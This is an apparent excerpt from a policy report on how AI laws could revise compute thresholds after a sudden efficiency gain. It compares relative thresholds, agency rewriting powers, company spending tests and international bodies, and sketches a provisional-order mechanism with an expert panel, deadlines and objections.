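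Effective compute has no equivalent to the agreed basket of goods that a price index uses to measure inflation, so somebody has to choose the performance measure. That choice largely decides which models the law covers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that effective compute doesn't account for better defences.

A sudden advance would also be hard to account for because only one company would have the new method at first. If officials put its tenfold gain into a conversion rate for the whole industry, the rate would give too high a figure for every model that other companies had trained the old way. Officials could instead calculate a separate rate for each model, but companies would then be likely to dispute each calculation.

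### A threshold that follows the largest training run

A threshold can also rise automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning compared this design with fixed thresholds in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90% ranges). Under the relative threshold, the number of newly covered models stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028 in their median forecast.

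The figures for the fixed threshold are running totals and those for the relative threshold are yearly, so the gap is smaller than it looks. If models stayed subject to the rules once covered, the relative threshold would cover about 60 models after four years, compared with the median of 165 for a fixed threshold of 10^25. A regulator with 40 staff would still have far fewer models to oversee.

This design suits a law meant to monitor the most advanced models, but it fails the test case because a better method does not lower the threshold. If the largest run had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, more than thirty times the compute of the new model.

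One company could also change everyone else's duties. If it trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise tenfold, and rivals' new models at 10^26 would fall outside the law even though they were as capable as similar models it had covered the week before. Legislators could limit this by basing the threshold on the fifth-largest training run instead of the largest, or by delaying each rise for a year. They would also have to make companies disclose how much compute they used, since outsiders often have only estimates. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should be able to correct a threshold even if it moves automatically.

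### An agency that can rewrite the definition

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, proposed a much broader power in a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The bill sorted AI systems into tiers. According to *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the text, a system would initially be of "medium concern" if its final training run used at least 10^24 FLOP, which he thought was too low. The next tier had no such compute threshold and covered systems that were near the frontier or had a capability that could pose major security risks.

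The bill would let an Administrator rewrite its technical thresholds and definitions to keep up with changes such as better algorithms. That makes it more adaptable than the FRONTIER Act, which would only let officials raise the threshold. In the test case, the Administrator could lower the threshold, change the metric, or both.

The power was broad but not very fast, because the Administrator would have used ordinary notice and comment, which takes about five months even when hurried. The bill had separate emergency powers. A critic had said these would last six months, but Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, wrote in his *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that they would lapse after two months without the president's approval. A short limit is sensible, but a president deciding whether to extend the powers would be checking his own administration. The Center's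 *Model Legislation* (2025), a successor bill, kept emergency powers and added permits based on private audits.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, wants Congress to direct the US testing body CAISI to develop a dynamic definition based on capabilities, in consultation with companies. Such a definition would cover the model in the test case as soon as somebody tested it. But developers would not know before training whether the law applied, and the definition would depend on CAISI, which recently had no permanent director.

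### Rules for companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes basing the trigger on the developer instead of the model. Its sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Including planned spending avoids the delay in the American state laws, whose revenue tests use only the previous year's figures.

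Much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case is that training compute is hard to count. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and a law has to specify whether the repeated operations count twice. If models one day keep learning while people use them, the total might never stop growing. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a regulated model that discovers a more efficient design for its successor. The successor may then need too little compute to be regulated, and legislators would have to decide whether to regulate it anyway because its predecessor was.

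A spending test avoids these questions and needs fewer updates, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. It can also cover dangers that no model threshold addresses, such as a company's failure to protect a valuable training method from theft. Ball argued earlier, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that even thresholds designed to adjust over time have a weakness, because they treat the model as the unit to regulate.

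A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that so few firms are at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. They accept that if dangerous capabilities spread to smaller firms, their approach might be inadequate, though still necessary for the leading companies. They admit that they have no very good answer for the smaller firms.

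In the test case, the law covers the new model on the day of release, without any update, if it comes from a company that spends $1 billion a year, but does not cover it if it comes from a start-up. Renting the chips for 1.5 × 10^24 operations costs about $1 million, so even with salaries and failed experiments a start-up could stay far below the limit.

Company-based rules are therefore a good foundation for regulating the largest developers, but they can't replace a threshold that regulators can lower. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid that covers all the activities of any developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP. This would include a large company's small, efficient models.

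### International limits

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear facilities, to harmonise and monitor national rules. Countries would base those rules on a compute threshold, which Belfield intends to rise over time so that it affects only a few systems. Belfield also suggests selling the newest chips only to developers that accept oversight, which would give the rules some force in countries where a national regulator has no power.

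An international body that could lower the compute limit would face a harder problem, because governments rarely let experts change their obligations. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, comes unusually close to allowing this. Expert panels advise its members, who can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already controls if two-thirds vote in favor. The new limits bind every member without a new treaty, but they normally take effect only six months after official notice.

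That is too slow for a sudden advance. An international body could help more quickly by producing evidence, as the American and British institutes did when they tested Kimi K3 together in a week. Each government could then use the shared finding under its own emergency procedure.

### An illustrative mechanism

The illustrative mechanism below combines parts of these designs with safeguards from other fields. It is not a published proposal, and its numbers are examples.

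The statute sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and lets a regulator move it between 10^24 and 10^26. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^24 FLOP must give the regulator a contact address and keep a record of the operations used, but has no other duties until the threshold covers the model. The contact addresses let the regulator reach affected developers within a day, as the FAA can reach aircraft operators.

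A standing panel of experts has its own staff, chips and private tests. It opens a case when a developer reports a large gain in efficiency, a government testing institute asks it to, or three of its members want to. Within five days it must decide whether a model below the threshold performs like models above it. It doesn't yet have to decide whether the developer's method would work for others. The panel publishes its answer, the test scores and any dissent.

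If the answer is yes, the regulator can issue a provisional order that lowers the threshold only as far as the finding supports. The regulator publishes its reasons and the evidence, but not the details of the method. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a rule describing a dangerous algorithm could give valuable secrets to foreign adversaries, and published reasons that describe one could do the same.

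At first, the order requires each affected developer to report only its model's compute total, its release date and the results of any tests it has done. After a month, developers must also test for dangerous capabilities and report incidents, but only if the panel makes a second finding that other developers could probably reproduce the gain.

A developer can rebut the order by showing that its model lacks the capabilities in question, for example because it used an older method. If the regulator doesn't decide on the rebuttal within 14 days, the developer's only remaining duty is notification. The order lasts 90 days. The legislature can extend it once, by up to nine months, to give the regulator time to make a permanent rule through the ordinary procedure. The regulator can't issue a second order on the same evidence.

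| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | A company releases an unusually efficient model |
| 1 | The panel opens a case and asks for the compute records |
| 2 to 5 | The panel tests the model |
| 6 | The panel publishes its first finding |
| 7 | The regulator publishes the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 14 | Developers send their notifications and first rebuttals |
| 28 | The regulator decides those rebuttals |
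| 30 | The panel publishes its second finding, and the regulator either withdraws the order or starts the testing duties |
| 60 | The panel reports to the legislature, and the regulator proposes a permanent threshold |
| By 90 | The legislature votes on an extension |
| 97 | The order expires unless the legislature has extended it |

Each legal system would need a different statute to allow this. Britain's made affirmative procedure is already close, because the instrument takes effect before Parliament votes and lapses if Parliament doesn't approve it. The EU would have to add an urgency procedure to Article 97 of the AI Act. In the United States, extending the revised threshold would require an ordinary law, passed by both houses and signed by the president, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't control an agency's decision by a vote of one house.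 The authorizing statute could still set an expiry date and guarantee a quick vote on the extension that a minority of senators couldn't block.

### If the tenfold gain is real

In the test case, the panel finds by day 6 that the new model matches models trained with about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The regulator lowers the threshold to 10^24 FLOP the next day.

The panel then has about three weeks to study the method. It could train a small model with 10^22 FLOP using the new method, and a series of models with up to 10^23 FLOP using the old one. This would show how much compute the old method needs for the same result. Renting chips for the largest run would cost about $70,000, and about 660 Nvidia A100 chips running at 40% of capacity could finish it in two weeks. But that run would use only a hundredth of the compute of the runs the threshold covers, and the amount of compute a method saves can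 change with scale.

Suppose the experiments and the developers' notifications together suggest a sevenfold gain. The panel reports this on day 30, and the regulator raises the provisional threshold to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The original model is still covered, but developers with models just above 10^24 FLOP no longer have to do anything.

The order comes a week too late to affect the original release, but it works better against imitators. If imitators took as long to train their models as DeepSeek took to train V3, the first would finish training around day 55, after the testing duties had begun. An ordinary EU delegated act would leave them uncovered for about another six months.

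For those competitors, a four-week procedure would work almost as well as a seven-day one. The extra speed matters mainly for developers who have already found a similar method and have a model ready to release.

The panel could act before the first release only if the company warned it. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest making large developers disclose major decisions that are likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, including the use of a new form of training or algorithmic design. A confidential report would let the panel start its case while the model was still in training. A company might keep quiet if it expected an order to follow, so the law would need penalties for concealment. A start-up below the spending limit would still have no duty to report.

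### If it is a false alarm

Now suppose the company's claim is wrong. The model performs just as well in the panel's tests, and the regulator issues the same order on day 7. The training records then show that the company distilled the model from a much larger one and left the larger model's compute out of its total. In the panel's experiments, the claimed tenfold gain turns out to be only 1.3-fold.

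The regulator withdraws the order on day 30. By then, every developer with a model between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP has checked its records and sent in a report, which might take a few days of staff time. Nobody has had to run new tests or delay a release. The company's own model may still be dangerous, but the regulator can designate that model individually, as the EU can, without lowering the threshold for everyone else.

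The low cost of a mistake is the main reason to begin with notification. Let p be the probability that the gain is real, B the benefit of acting if it is, and C the cost of acting if it isn't. An order is then worth issuing when

p > C / (B + C).

If a mistaken order would do a tenth as much harm as a justified one would prevent, the regulator should act whenever the probability that the order is justified is above about 9%. If the two harms are equal, it should wait until the probability is above 50%. Nobody can measure either harm precisely, but the formula shows why evidence that justifies asking for a report may not justify heavier duties.

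The panel could also miss a dangerous model, for example if its five days of tests covered only cyber skills and the model was dangerous in biology. It should therefore be able to reopen a case whenever it gets new evidence.

### Objections from developers

A developer may have planned a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP to stay below the threshold, and be halfway through when an order covers it. Exempting all runs already under way would be the simplest protection, but it would also exempt the companies that used the new method first. A better rule would require notification from everyone and give developers with unfinished runs an extra 60 days to begin the heavier duties, unless they release the model sooner. Developers would still face some uncertainty, but the statutory range limits it, because no order can cover a run below 10^24 FLOP.

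Uncertainty about how compute is counted is harder to limit. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends regularly updating both the thresholds and the standards for measuring compute. In an emergency, though, the regulator should not change the counting method while a provisional order revising the threshold is in force, because a developer couldn't tell which change had brought it under the law.

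Five days of testing is thin evidence for a rule that applies to a whole industry, as developers could fairly object, and the panel's second finding would still be uncertain after a month. The mechanism limits what officials can do with weak evidence, but it doesn't improve the evidence. If legislators wanted the first order to impose testing or stop releases, they should require much stronger proof, which would make the procedure slower.

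### Objections about power

A government could use a fast procedure to punish a company it dislikes. Recent events in the United States make this a practical concern. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the Trump administration's use of export controls against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every future frontier model. In June 2026, the federal government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ban that the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, called "chaotic". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, reported in August that the administration was regularly blocking model releases on unspecified criteria.

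All three organisations have their own political aims, but they all give examples of the same problem, which is that officials acted quickly without a published test that anyone could hold them to. The Center for American Progress adds that the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for frontier models in early August and declined to publish it. A procedure with a fixed range, a public finding and an expiry date would give officials less freedom than they had in these cases.

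Misuse would still be possible. A regulator could choose 4 × 10^24 FLOP because a disfavoured company's model had used slightly more, so it would have to explain why the evidence supported that number and not another. A president who could dismiss the panel's members might also get whatever finding he wanted. Long, staggered terms and appointments by more than one authority would make this harder. An administration could also ignore the panel and use export controls or other existing powers instead, unless the statute restricted those too.

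Companies could also influence the panel, because it would need people who understand current training methods, and many of them work or have worked for AI developers. The law could bar members from cases involving a recent employer and require their meetings with companies to be disclosed. Having its own chips and tests matters more, because without them the panel would have to rely on the developer's figures, as the FAA relied on Boeing's.

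Another danger is that officials may follow every step and still face little scrutiny. The libertarian Reason Foundation raised a similar concern about New York's AI law in *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*. Under the illustrative mechanism, the executive has 90 days before legislators must agree, and legislators may then approve an extension without much thought. Congress did much the same with the temporary ban on fentanyl variants.

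Two changes to the vote would help. Legislators should be able to choose any number within the range, so that those who think 10^24 is too low can vote for 3 × 10^24 without ending the order. They should also receive the panel's report 30 days before the vote, including what the panel has learned since its first finding. If the panel has learned nothing, legislators have a good reason to let the order lapse.

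Courts would have to review these orders faster than usual, because most cases would otherwise take longer than the order lasted. A developer should be able to get a hearing within days and a ruling within about a month. The judge would check whether the panel had made the required finding and whether the regulator had explained its threshold, but would not decide whether the efficiency estimate was correct.

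Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* asks how long a review can last under the American voluntary system and what happens when time runs out. A law should specify what happens when each deadline expires. In this mechanism, a missed deadline always favours the developer. If the panel does not reach a first finding in time, there is no order, and if it does not reach a second, the order ends. This protects developers against indefinite duties but also gives them a reason to obstruct the panel, so the clock should stop while a company withholds its records.

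### Lowering and raising the threshold

The provisional order in this mechanism can only lower the threshold, because lowering and raising it put different people at risk.

A lower threshold imposes duties on particular developers, some of whom relied on the old number when they bought chips and planned products. They need notice, a chance to answer the evidence and a date when the duties end. If the regulator turns out to be wrong, it can withdraw the order that lowered the threshold, and the developers will have lost some time and money.

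Raising the threshold takes protection away from the public. Developers might release newly exempt models without testing them, and lowering the threshold later would not undo those releases. Companies that want an exemption have lawyers and a clear financial interest in the decision, but the people at risk are unlikely to take part because nobody knows in advance who an untested model would harm.

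An increase should therefore follow the ordinary procedure. The regulator should publish the panel's advice and the list of newly exempt models before the public comments, and it should have to show why those models no longer need watching. Developers of the newly exempt models should keep reporting serious incidents for perhaps a year, so that the regulator can find out whether raising the threshold was a mistake.

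The default when legislators don't vote should differ too. A provisional reduction lapses and the old, higher threshold returns, while a proposed increase should not take effect, so the old, lower threshold stays. Developers with harmless models would have to wait longer for relief under this rule, but they could still use the right of rebuttal in the meantime.
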